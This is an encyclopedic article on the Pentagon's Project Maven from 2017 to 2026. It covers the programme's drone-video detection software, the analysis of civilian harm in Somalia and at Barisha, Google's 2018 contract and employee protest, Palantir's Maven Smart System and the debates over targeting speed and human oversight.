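# Project Maven: the Pentagon's AI targeting programme from 2017 to 2026

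## How Project Maven began and how its software read drone video (2017–2019)

Project Maven is a United States military programme that uses artificial intelligence to pick out things of military interest in surveillance data. The Pentagon started it in April 2017 as a small effort to help analysts review drone video. It has since grown into the Maven Smart System, a shared map and targeting tool. US headquarters around the world now use it, and American forces used it in the 2026 war with Iran. Much of what the US military does with AI today descends from the programme. Maven also directly affects how soldiers decide whom to attack, and both its supporters and its critics have made large claims about this on rather little published evidence.

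Soldiers call the steps that lead to an attack the kill chain. One common version has six: identify a possible target, locate it, filter the candidates down to lawful targets, prioritise those, assign each one to a unit that can hit it, and fire. Maven's first software worked only on the first step, by marking objects in video. A marked object is a detection, not yet a target, because the mark doesn't show, for example, who is driving a pickup truck.

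### Too much video, and a memo

By 2017 American drones were filming far more than anyone could watch. Allen (2017), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, said that a single drone produced many terabytes a day and that a team of analysts working around the clock could get through only a fraction of it. Analysts did the dull work of counting cars or people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet or a PowerPoint slide. Nobody looked at most of the footage, though it had obvious uses. After a roadside bomb went off in Iraq, for example, analysts could rewind the video to see who had planted the bomb and where they had come from.

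Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, signed a memo on 26 April 2017 that created the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, the official name of Project Maven. The team's first job was to supply software for "object detection, classification, and alerts" in drone video, according to the trade publication Breaking Defense. Work wanted a first report within five days, and then wanted new technology added to existing programmes in "90-day sprints", although Pentagon purchases normally take years. He put the team under the undersecretary of defense for intelligence, which formally made Maven an intelligence project.

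Air Force Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan directed the project, and Marine Colonel Drew Cukor ran it day to day. They began with a budget of about $70 million and a team of six. None of the six was an expert in AI or even computer science, so the project had to get that expertise from companies, including Google.

Work and Cukor had different reasons for pursuing the project. Work was thinking about China. He had watched the Chinese military spend a decade studying American weak points, Katrina Manson told The Wire China. Manson is a Bloomberg reporter whose 2026 book on Maven is the source of most of what the public knows about its early years. Work sometimes joined the Breakfast Club, an informal group of defence and intelligence officials who discussed how the United States could keep its technological lead. He believed that nuclear weapons and then precision-guided weapons had kept the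 country ahead, and that AI and autonomy would have to do so next. Cukor had an older, more practical grievance. As an intelligence officer in Afghanistan, he had once hauled a computer server to Kandahar that was useful mainly as a heater, and he had struggled to get usable records on roadside bombs, the main killer of American troops there.

Accounts differ on how far the founders had targeting in mind from the start, because officials played it down at the time. In July 2017 Cukor told a conference that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon" and would complement the human operator, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. Yet in the same speech he spoke of increasing "the ability of weapon systems to detect objects", which suggests a purpose beyond sparing analysts some counting. Manson,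 in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from her book, writes that Cukor and his backers wanted from the outset to target people and objects with the help of AI. Work similarly told her that he aimed for what he called "autonomy at rest", a digital system that would find targets and act as mission control. These accounts are compatible if Cukor's remark about selecting targets described only what the software could do in 2017, but it left out a good deal about where the project was heading.

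### From labelled images to boxes on a screen

Computer vision software learns from labelled examples, so people first went through images from drone footage, marked the objects in them and gave each object a class. The team started with 38 classes, chosen for the fight against the Islamic State group, or ISIS. By December 2017, Allen reported, people had labelled more than 150,000 images, and the team hoped to reach a million by the end of January. It needed that many because the same truck looks different from another height, at another angle or in a blurrier picture, and a model performs poorly in conditions missing from its examples.

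Labelling went worse than these totals suggest. Manson told The Wire China that the Pentagon had years of old footage in cupboards, but the team could not integrate it with current systems. Volunteers from the military services labelled inconsistently, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. The team then tried several commercial firms, with mixed results. Bad labels train a model to make mistakes, and they also make its test results unreliable if testers draw their answer key from the same labels.

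Next, engineers trained a neural network, which is essentially a very long formula with many adjustable numbers. The network takes in an image and predicts which objects are in it and where they are. A training program compares those predictions with the human labels, measures the error, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this for each batch of images and goes through the whole collection many times. This requires many graphics processors. Allen judged the Pentagon's existing computing practically useless for the task, so Maven had to build its own.

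Once trained, the network runs on the video one frame at a time. For each object it finds, a detector of this general kind produces the corners of a box, a class such as "vehicle", and a score for how strongly the object matches that class. The software draws each box that scores above a set threshold on the video, and an analyst interprets the result. Cukor hoped the software would let an analyst do two or three times as much work.

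A detector raises a false alarm when it draws a box with no such object in it, and it misses an object when it draws no box around it. Lowering the threshold catches more real objects but also produces more false alarms. Suppose some test footage contains 100 trucks and the software draws 120 boxes, 80 of them around trucks. It has missed 20 trucks and raised 40 false alarms. Its recall, the share of trucks it found, is 80%, and its precision, the share of its boxes that were right, is 67%. In everyday speech, people could call either number, or various blends of the two, the detector's "accuracy".

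Only one set of early accuracy figures is in circulation. Manson's book puts the first Maven models' detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%, according to *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of later reporting on the news site Bot Mutiny. Without a definition of accuracy, it is hard to know whether the models were missing most objects or burying the real ones under false boxes, which would be quite different problems for an analyst. The figures are poor either way, but Manson told The Wire China that the team had no baseline for human analysts, and so could not easily establish whether the software did better or worse than the people it was meant to help. The software's defenders add that the comparison is unfair in any case, since software can sweep areas that no human staff could cover and pass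 the results to people for checking. That is a fair point about scale, but it assumes that someone has time to check.

The boxes that Maven's first version drew around objects also flickered, a problem that tests on still images do not reveal. In video at 30 frames a second, a detector that finds a given truck in 90% of frames will miss it in about three frames every second, and the box disappears each time. If the misses were independent, the chance of getting through a full second without one would be 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. Even at 99%, the box would vanish roughly once every three seconds. Real misses tend to cluster because neighbouring frames look alike, so the box may disappear for longer and then hold steady for a while. The usual remedy is to add tracking, which carries a box across short gaps on the assumption that the truck is still there.

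### Somalia and the campaign against ISIS

The first algorithms reached analysts supporting drone missions against ISIS in early December 2017, just over six months after the project received funding. Allen wrote that month that the result was a "frankly incredible success" and reported strong praise from users. Maven's software also went to Baledogle, an airfield in Somalia from which US special forces were fighting the insurgent group al-Shabaab, and Manson's account of what happened there is much less favourable.

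Somalia was chosen partly because someone on the team knew a commander there, at a time when the military services were resisting the project. A failure there would also not "ruffle so many feathers", Manson told Hendrix (2026) in the podcast interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The software was hard to install on old military computers. When it ran, boxes blinked on and off, and the model marked everything in sight. Analysts found it distracting and quickly stopped using it.

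The team then sent someone who knew the work of watching drone feeds. This person joined the analysts as, in effect, unpaid extra help, coaxed them into trying the software again, and began adjusting it with them. Some changes were very basic, such as marking a person with an outline instead of a solid blob, which could hide a weapon on their shoulder. Even the man whose job was to sell Maven to the unit had thought it would never work, but eventually, during a tense live operation, the software marked a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had spotted.

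The story probably did more for Maven inside the military than any test score, but it is thin evidence that the software worked well. One correct detection shows that the software could sometimes pick out what trained people had missed. Judging whether it helped on balance would require knowing how many people it failed to mark over the same weeks, and how often analysts followed up a false detection, such as a goat. No such counts are public. Manson also told Hendrix that the system remained "extremely shonky for years after that", which is hard to reconcile with Allen's verdict. Her account deserves more weight on how well the early software worked, because she had years of hindsight and interviews with the people involved, whereas Allen was writing within weeks of the first deployment, about speed of delivery as much as performance.

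Cukor sent out software in this condition because he believed that it would improve, and that soldiers would learn to work with it and trust it, only through use in real wars. Somalia gives the argument some support, since the repairs came from sitting beside analysts. But the argument is harder to accept when an error may harm somebody on the ground rather than just annoy an analyst. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration work, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars, and she writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high". That was presumably true for the unit and the Pentagon, but Somalis living under the drones faced the same risks as anyone else.

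### Strikes and civilian deaths in Somalia

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) investigates whether Maven changed those risks. Shabibi published it in November 2026 for Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm from military action, and a version appeared the same day in The Intercept as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). The investigation compares the two years before Maven arrived in Somalia in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny took the counts below from The Intercept's article, and the deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

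| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths roughly tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The greater number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19.

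The second part is statistically weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. The shares differ by about 6 percentage points, with a standard error of about the same size, so chance alone could easily produce the difference. The rise in the number of strikes is far too large to be due to chance and needs another explanation.

Looser rules for strikes are an obvious possible cause besides Maven. In March 2017 President Donald Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes. That change would probably lead to more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike, and the table shows both. The Intercept also mentions a wider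 use of private contractors. The causes are harder to separate because the looser rules already applied for about the last nine months of the "before" period, so they affect the baseline too.

Maven could still have contributed. It was meant to help find more targets and speed up the work, and more strikes would be consistent with that. But according to Manson, analysts in Somalia switched the software off soon after it arrived, and it is unclear how many strikes involved it in the following months. To settle the matter, researchers would need to know which strikes involved Maven and compare them with strikes under the same rules that did not. The Pentagon rarely discloses this, and The Intercept calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across a large enough sample. Its narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence of AI having reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, is better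 supported than its headline, which suggests a causal link. Palantir, the company that later built the Maven Smart System, responded that the technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The Somali record provides no evidence for that claim, though it may be true.

The death counts are also somewhat uncertain. Airwars relies heavily on local reports. Its *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths for the whole Somali campaign at 91 to 167, in incidents that either the US has confirmed or at least two credible sources have reported. The US military has confirmed five. In early 2020 it admitted to only two, a woman and a child who died in a strike near El Buur in April 2018 (The Intercept, 2020). Airwars may also attribute other forces' strikes to the United States. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes*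 warns that several foreign forces operate there and that a Somali government reference to "international partners" need not mean Americans. Still, such errors would not produce a jump from 64 strikes to 153 unless they changed sharply around the end of 2017.

By Manson's account, Cukor wanted fewer of the mistakes that killed civilians, allies and American troops. But an Inside Story review of her book says the team was mainly concerned with soldiers' lives and seems to have given little attention to reducing civilian casualties.

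### The Barisha strike

The same investigation describes a strike in which Maven's part is clearer. In late October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, a village in north-western Syria. Barakat, a 35-year-old father of five, was riding home about 300 metres away with two friends after a day's work at an olive press. Most American surveillance was pointing at the compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopter fire killed Barakat's friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

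The software's role in the raid first became public in 2026, in Manson's book. A commander made the decision, so Shabibi overstates that role in calling the result an "AI-powered attack". But the detection mattered, because without it the Americans might never have noticed the vehicle. It was also correct by the measures engineers use, since the software marked a vehicle that was there, much as it had marked the person in the Somali bushes. If the three men were civilians, as Barakat maintains, the failure came at the third step of the kill chain, where somebody has to establish that a target is lawful, and a more accurate detector would not have prevented it.

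The US military rejected Barakat's claim. After an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, the Pentagon opened a second review, and it has never released the results.

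## Google's contract, the staff protest and the withdrawal (2018)

Cukor regarded Google as the best AI company in the world and wanted its best researchers on Maven. He approached DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, and got no reply, Manson told Hendrix. Google Brain, another Google research group, showed no interest either. He ended up with Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and was looking for customers.

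Google Cloud took on two pieces of work. Its engineers would train computer vision models to find and classify objects in drone video. They would also, Cukor hoped, build a digital map showing where those objects were and what else the military knew about them, which Manson likens to a Google Earth for war. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes a white dot that Cukor wanted on the map, which a user could click to take its coordinates and target it. The public argument in 2018 was mostly about the models, which covered only the first step of the kill chain, although the map would have extended much further along it.

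### What the contract was worth

Google won the work in September 2017 through ECS Federal, a Virginia company that held the contract with the Pentagon. The contract barred press releases unless both sides agreed.

When the news came out, Diane Greene, the chief executive of Google Cloud, told staff that the contract was "only" for $9 million. But The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) reported, from internal emails, that Aileen Black of Google's defence sales team had put the whole deal at $25–30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. It isn't clear how the two figures relate, though Greene's may have covered only a first instalment.

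Black also wrote that she expected "spend" of $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept took this to mean Google's expected revenue, and other outlets have repeated that reading. But her wording could equally refer to the Pentagon's spending on all of Maven, which fits later budgets better, since the Pentagon asked for $250 million for the entire programme in fiscal 2021.

The contract was worth more to Google than its price. Black described it as "directly related" to a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, which Google hoped to win. The Pentagon was also speeding up Google's security certification, which she called "priceless". Google needed the help because Amazon and Microsoft already sold cloud services for secret data and Google did not. Employees who heard only the $9 million figure would have had little idea why their managers cared about the deal.

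Fei-Fei Li, Google Cloud's chief scientist, warned colleagues that the deal was "red meat to the media" and worried that the media would report that Google was secretly building AI weapons. Black predicted that the news would get out anyway and suggested releasing it on Google's own terms, but the company never did.

### The protest

Word of the project spread on an internal Google mailing list in late February 2018. On 6 March, Conger and Cameron broke the story on the technology site Gizmodo in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. Google told them its technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only". It also said it was supplying TensorFlow, its free machine-learning library, for use on unclassified data.

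The $15 million fee and an internal timeline are hard to reconcile with the TensorFlow defence, which implied that Google was giving the Pentagon little it couldn't have downloaded itself. The timeline shows Google's engineers working continually with the military on the product and its user interface. In October 2017 a Google team went to Beale Air Force Base in California to meet the analysts who would start testing its software in June 2018. That schedule suggests that the flickering boxes in Somalia in late 2017 were mostly other companies' work.

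By 4 April, more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as Shane and Wakabayashi reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, their 2018 article for The New York Times. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," they wrote. They wanted Google to cancel its part in Maven and to publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". They added that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technologies (*April 2018 Open Letter*, reproduced by Software Ethics Casebook).

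Google's managers tried to win over the staff by staging a debate between Greene; Meredith Whittaker, a Google AI researcher who helped lead the protest; and Vint Cerf, a Google vice president and internet pioneer. The panel repeated it three times in one day so that offices around the world could watch.

In May, Gizmodo (2018) reported that about a dozen employees were resigning and that nearly 4,000 had signed the letter. The departing employees objected to the use of AI in drone warfare, and several also complained that executives had stopped listening. Google had promised staff an update on its ethics policy within a few weeks, but the work seemed to have stalled. One employee said the company should have settled such questions before it signed the contract.

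Outside academics joined the protest in the same month. Their letter had more than 90 signatories at its release, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*, and more than 700 by 1 June. Its authors included Lucy Suchman and Peter Asaro, who had both testified on autonomous weapons at the United Nations, and Lilly Irani, a former Google employee. They called for Google to end its work on Maven and for an international treaty banning autonomous weapons. They also wanted Google to promise never to put the personal data it collects to military use.

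The Tech Workers Coalition, an activist group, tried to spread the protest to the rest of the industry but had little success. It asked Amazon, Microsoft and IBM to refuse Pentagon work, but its petition had only about 300 signatures by mid-2018.

### What Google conceded

On Friday 1 June, Greene told her staff that Google would not renew the contract. Work would continue until the contract expired in March 2019. The Intercept (2018) reported that the company had not ruled out other military AI contracts. The employees had won an end to Google's role in Maven, but not a ban on warfare technology.

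Pichai published a set of AI principles later that month. Google said it would not design or deploy AI for weapons or other technologies whose main purpose or use was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. It also ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. C4ISRNET, a defence trade publication, judged that the only firm prohibition was on AI made specifically for weapons, since the rest depended on how Google interpreted norms and described each project.

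Google never had to decide publicly whether the principles ruled out Maven itself, because it had already announced that it was leaving the project. The same code that marks trucks in video could warn a patrol of an ambush or help somebody plan an attack on a camp. A map with a dot for taking target coordinates is much harder to defend as anything but direct help with injuring people.

Google's withdrawal was also only partial. The Intercept (2019) obtained an email from early 2019 in which Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff that an unnamed company would take over the work and run some of it on servers rented from Google's ordinary cloud service. Walker said that Google's internal ethics review had approved the new supplier.

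### Was Maven meant for targeting?

In the staff debate, Greene insisted that Maven did not use AI for offensive purposes. Whittaker replied that it would be hard to set any limit on its uses, according to a New York Times account quoted in Boing Boing's *Leaked memos reveal the deep divisions within Google over Pentagon contract* (2018).

They were partly talking about different things. Greene's claim was roughly accurate as a description of the models, which drew boxes on video and left the interpretation to an analyst. But the software was "non-offensive" only in the very narrow sense that a person acted on its output. Analysts watching drone feeds in the war against ISIS were often looking for somebody to strike, and by The Intercept's account, the Pentagon had asked bidders for technology that would help them "better target bombing strikes".

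Manson's later reporting strongly supports the protesters' view of where the work was heading. She told Hendrix that she could trace the intention to do targeting "quite robustly", despite the official denials. The Maven Smart System now provides much of the "autonomy at rest" that Work wanted, by identifying targets and pairing them with weapons. He also wanted "autonomy on the move", meaning machines in the air, on the water or under it that would cross the front lines ahead of soldiers. According to Manson, even in its early days the team was trying to put AI on the drones themselves, and perhaps on missiles.

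Work and Cukor gave Manson these accounts years later, when Maven had become a targeting system and they had good reason to say that had been the plan all along. But Cukor had already talked in July 2017 about helping weapon systems to detect objects, which fits their accounts. It is less clear how much Google knew. The leaked emails show that some managers feared the public would connect their work with weapons, but not that anyone at Google had seen a plan for choosing targets.

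The protesters were right that the military wanted autonomous weapons, but it has found them much harder to build than a targeting map. Commanders using the Maven Smart System still make the final decision to strike, Manson told Hendrix. The Pentagon did later try to put Maven's algorithms on drones that would recognise Chinese warships, but this went badly. Spray on a camera lens could make the software lose track of a ship, and the drone makers preferred their own software.

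### The case for staying

Supporters of Maven thought Google had made a moral mistake. Work complained at a conference in 2018 that the company's employees seemed more willing to contribute to AI in China than to help their own military. Captain Sean Heritage, who then ran the Pentagon's technology office in Silicon Valley, repeated the point approvingly to C4ISRNET. Employees could have answered this charge of inconsistency by objecting to the work in China as well.

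Heritage's stronger argument was that Maven was "focused on minimizing collateral damage on the battlefield", meaning harm to civilians and their property. American forces were going to carry out drone strikes with or without Google. If analysts were missing most of what their cameras recorded, software that spotted a family near a target could lead someone to call off a strike. On this view, when a skilled company withdraws, the military is left with worse software and civilians face greater risk.

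The argument works best for mistakes of perception, where nobody noticed the family. It is much weaker for cases like the Barisha strike, where the software correctly found a vehicle and the dispute is about who was in it. It also assumes that commanders will use the time they save to check targets. They may look for more targets instead, and Maven's founders wanted speed as well as accuracy. The Somali figures give no evidence that civilian harm fell, although they cannot isolate Maven's effect. Google's employees had no good way to find out whether commanders would check targets more carefully or look for more of them, because companies rarely learn how the military uses their products in classified operations. I think the weakest point in the case for staying is that engineers would have had to trust a customer whose public account of the project was already incomplete.

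AI researchers outside Google mostly sided with the protesters. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. They contacted 3,030 researchers between 16 September and 13 October 2019, and 524 completed at least part of the survey. Of these, 59% supported Google's decision to withdraw, including 38% who strongly supported it, and only 9% opposed it.

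Only 17% of the people contacted responded, and those with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. Zhang and colleagues found no worrying sign of such bias, but academics were overrepresented, and the sample probably missed many engineers who build products and don't publish. Respondents did not oppose all military work. While 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, only 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. Maven's early software was closest to surveillance, so many who backed the withdrawal may have suspected, like Whittaker, that its use would expand beyond surveillance.

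### What the withdrawal changed

After Google withdrew, other firms kept working on Maven's models, and Cukor took his idea for a map to Palantir. Google became warier of defence work for some years, and protests became harder to organise there. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, told *Fortune* that the company shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network afterwards.

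In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its published principles. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini, its family of general-purpose AI models, on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Under the agreement, the technology is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who said this wording does not bind the Pentagon. One legal researcher added that Google must remove technical safeguards if they block a lawful use. In May, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* listed Google among eight companies cleared to supply AI for those networks.

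Google's staff protested again just before the deal, when more than 600 of them asked Pichai to refuse all classified work with the Pentagon, as Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026) reported. Signatures later reached about 1,000, roughly a quarter of the 2018 total. Google told employees in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military and would continue.

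Several people have since left Google. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reports that a director resigned in June. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, explains his departure in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. In October the research engineer Sofia Liguori quit over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Google has not given up the agreement.

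The same tactic failed the second time, which Laura Nolan attributes to layoffs that have made technology workers easier to replace and more afraid of losing their jobs. Google's rivals had also signed similar terms, and the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic, another AI company, for refusing them. The product probably matters too. Maven required Google's engineers to build something for the military, and they could decline. Gemini already exists, so employees who object to its military use would have to stop working on Google's main AI product.

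DeepMind's British staff therefore voted in May to unionise, as Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered mediated talks. On 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that settles such disputes, to clear the way for a formal ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). About 1,000 employees would qualify for membership. Even if the unions win, staff might not gain a say over military customers, because the request Google turned down was for collective bargaining on "pay, hours and holiday", as a spokesperson described it in Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

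## The Maven Smart System and the Army exercises that tested it (2018–2024)

After Google decided to leave, Cukor telephoned Palantir, a data-analysis company he had known since about 2009. He flew out to pitch the map he had wanted from Google, which would show every intelligence feed on a single screen. Manson told Hendrix that Palantir needed persuading because it wanted to analyse the data as well as display it.

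Cukor already trusted the company's software. He had helped bring it to Afghanistan in 2011, where it gained 250 users within eight weeks and helped track details relevant to roadside bombs, such as fingerprints and weather. The software also revealed that US forces had raided one location at least 20 times, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book.

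Palantir spent about six months building a pilot in competition with others, including Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. Some rivals dropped out. Manson thinks Cukor always expected Palantir to win, and Cukor spent hours at its offices on Friday nights. People accused him of favouring the company, which he denies, and as far as Manson knows nobody upheld a complaint. A contest run this way is weak evidence that Palantir had the best product, though it may well have. The company badly needed the work, and one member of the project told Manson that Maven "brought Palantir back to life". Its business with the Pentagon had seemed to be winding down after it sued the Army in 2016 to get contracts.

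Maven kept using Google's computer vision models, which another company maintained, until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and ended its work on the project.

### From analysts to artillery

Maven's first detections appeared in whatever program an analyst was already using to watch drone video. If the analyst found something worth attacking, someone still had to pass the information to the people who could attack it. The military separates intelligence staff, who work out where the enemy is, from operations staff, who act on that information. Cukor had resented this separation since Afghanistan and wanted to deliver AI directly to operations staff.

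The Army first gave Maven a military intelligence brigade as its main contact, but Cukor found a more useful partner in the XVIII Airborne Corps, a headquarters at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, whose troops deploy to crises at short notice. Its commander, General Erik Kurilla, wanted the Army's first "AI-enabled Corps", and Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, an artilleryman, ran the work. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a case study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the friction that followed as money and technology that intelligence officials had intended for analysis went to helping artillery units fire. Maven had begun by counting cars for analysts, and by the end of 2020 it was sending coordinates to a missile launcher.

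### How a target moves through the system

Suppose a satellite photographs an enemy missile launcher. The image enters the Maven Smart System (MSS) alongside drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other data. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was drawing on 179 sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a June 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Before MSS, analysts might have had to consult several disconnected systems, and even collect printouts from terminals in different places. Cukor has said that they spent 97% of their time just gathering the data.

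A computer vision model searches the image and draws a yellow box around the launcher. Blue boxes mark friendly forces and off-limits places such as schools and hospitals, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, in which the education company DeepLearning.AI summarises Bloomberg's reporting. An analyst confirms or rejects the label. If the analyst confirms it, the staff still have to decide whether the launcher is a lawful target and how it ranks against other possible targets.

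Next, MSS lists the aircraft or other units that could attack the launcher and ranks them by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The request then goes up the chain of command inside the same software. If the commander approves, the order goes to the firing unit. Staff watch the result through the sensor feeds and store an assessment of the damage. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this used to take eight or nine systems, with people "literally moving detections left and right" between them.

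The software has therefore taken over most of the searching and data handling, and much of the work of matching weapons to targets. According to public descriptions, people still judge whether a target is lawful. The blue boxes can help staff avoid only places that somebody has already listed, such as known hospitals. They could not have protected Barakat and his friends on the road near Barisha, even if all three were civilians, because nobody could have listed their vehicle in advance.

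### How much people still decide

Manson spent time with the people building MSS in 2023 and 2024. In their diagram of the decision process, people originally acted at six points. Computers were replacing them at three of these points, and at a fourth the person was becoming a supervisor. Manson did not tell Hendrix which points.

American officials often promise that there will always be a "human in the loop". Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that people "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", a statement CSET quotes at the start of a later report on such systems. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons is weaker, calling for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In her conversation with Bateman, Manson called this wording vague and said it implied supervision rather than human decision-making (Bateman and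 Manson).

A human in the loop approves each strike, whereas under the policy's wording a commander might authorise software to attack any warship in a set area of sea for the next hour, and then watch. The looser wording has a practical justification, since a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. But it means that a promise to have a person approve every strike rests on current practice, which commanders can change more easily than a directive.

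A person can also be in the loop without contributing much. GZERO Media (2026) recounts Manson's description of an Army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them. That might be reasonable if the targets were obviously tanks, but judging it would require knowing how often targeters reject detections and how often they accept wrong ones, and the military has published neither figure. General Chris Donahue, who succeeded Kurilla at the corps, agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system and told her that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated".

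### Scarlet Dragon

The XVIII Airborne Corps developed MSS through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The first took place in December 2020, according to the government technology site MeriTalk. An algorithm found an inflatable tank in a commercial satellite image of Fort Bragg, and the system passed the data to a Marine missile launcher, which hit the tank. Getting a satellite company's image, an algorithm, an Army headquarters and a Marine launcher to work together was harder than detecting the tank, which was easy to spot because it stood in the open on the Army's own land.

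Later exercises were larger. In October 2021, staff scanned 7,200 square kilometres between Virginia and Georgia for possible targets before aircraft dropped two bombs on a range, according to C4ISRNET's *Army's Scarlet Dragon uses AI with Navy, Air Force and Marine assets* (2021). The February 2023 exercise included B-52 bombers, Apache helicopters and NATO allies. The U.S. Army's *Data-centric exercise showcases joint capabilities, lethality* says the exercise "demonstrated the accuracy and lethality" of the targeting, but gives no hit rates or error counts. The series was still running in December 2025, when soldiers used MSS to share targeting data while testing defences against drones, according to St Clair's *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters* (2025).

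Between exercises, developers worked in 90-day cycles. O'Callaghan set goals instead of fixed specifications, companies built prototypes, soldiers tried them in the next exercise, and the companies revised them. Probasco counted at least 21 companies, and some of the people she interviewed put the number as high as 70. ECS Federal, which had hired Google in 2017, added and dropped firms and sometimes gave several the same task. Company engineers sat beside soldiers during exercises, much as Maven's unpaid helper had sat with the analysts in Somalia. Some firms worked at a loss or before they had a contract, which suited the Army but would be hard for a small start-up to survive.

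Soldiers questioned the tools the companies gave them. One soldier's early opinion of AI for artillery was "This s--- don't work", and operators later switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling. Kurilla, however, judged the developers chiefly by how efficient targeting became. This standard let them abandon bad ideas quickly, but it also gave everyone involved a reason to measure and talk about speed.

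### The speed claims

Soldiers and officials have since reported several impressive figures. The table shows what each one measures and, where it can be calculated, the time per target.

| Claim | Who and when | What they counted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 hours, cut to 1 | O'Callaghan, October 2021 | Going from an identified target to a way of dealing with it | As stated |
| 743 minutes, cut to under 1 | Brigadier General John Cogbill, August 2024 | One "digital target pass" | As stated |
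| 30 an hour, raised to 80 | One targeting officer, February 2024 | Targets that officer could decide on | 120 seconds, then 45 |
| About 20 staff matching more than 2,000 | Probasco, August 2024 | Staff needed for similar "performance" | None |
| 1,000 an hour | Army goal, August 2024 | Decisions to choose or dismiss a target | 3.6 seconds |
| Under 100 a day, then 1,000, then 5,000 | Manson's reporting, 2026 | Targets "processed" | Over 14 minutes, then 86 seconds, then 17 |

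Air & Space Forces Magazine reported O'Callaghan's figure after the October 2021 exercise. The figure compares the new process with one that "might have taken as long as" five hours. Five hours is a worst case, so a comparison with the average time would probably show a smaller gain.

Cogbill, then the corps's deputy commander, gave the most dramatic comparison at a conference. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reported that the 743 minutes came from the first exercise in 2020. The corps was therefore comparing MSS with its own first attempt to connect these systems, and artillery units had long been hitting targets in well under 12 hours. The corps did get faster at sending a target to a launcher, but Cogbill's figures don't show how much of the final minute, if any, a person spends checking what the target is.

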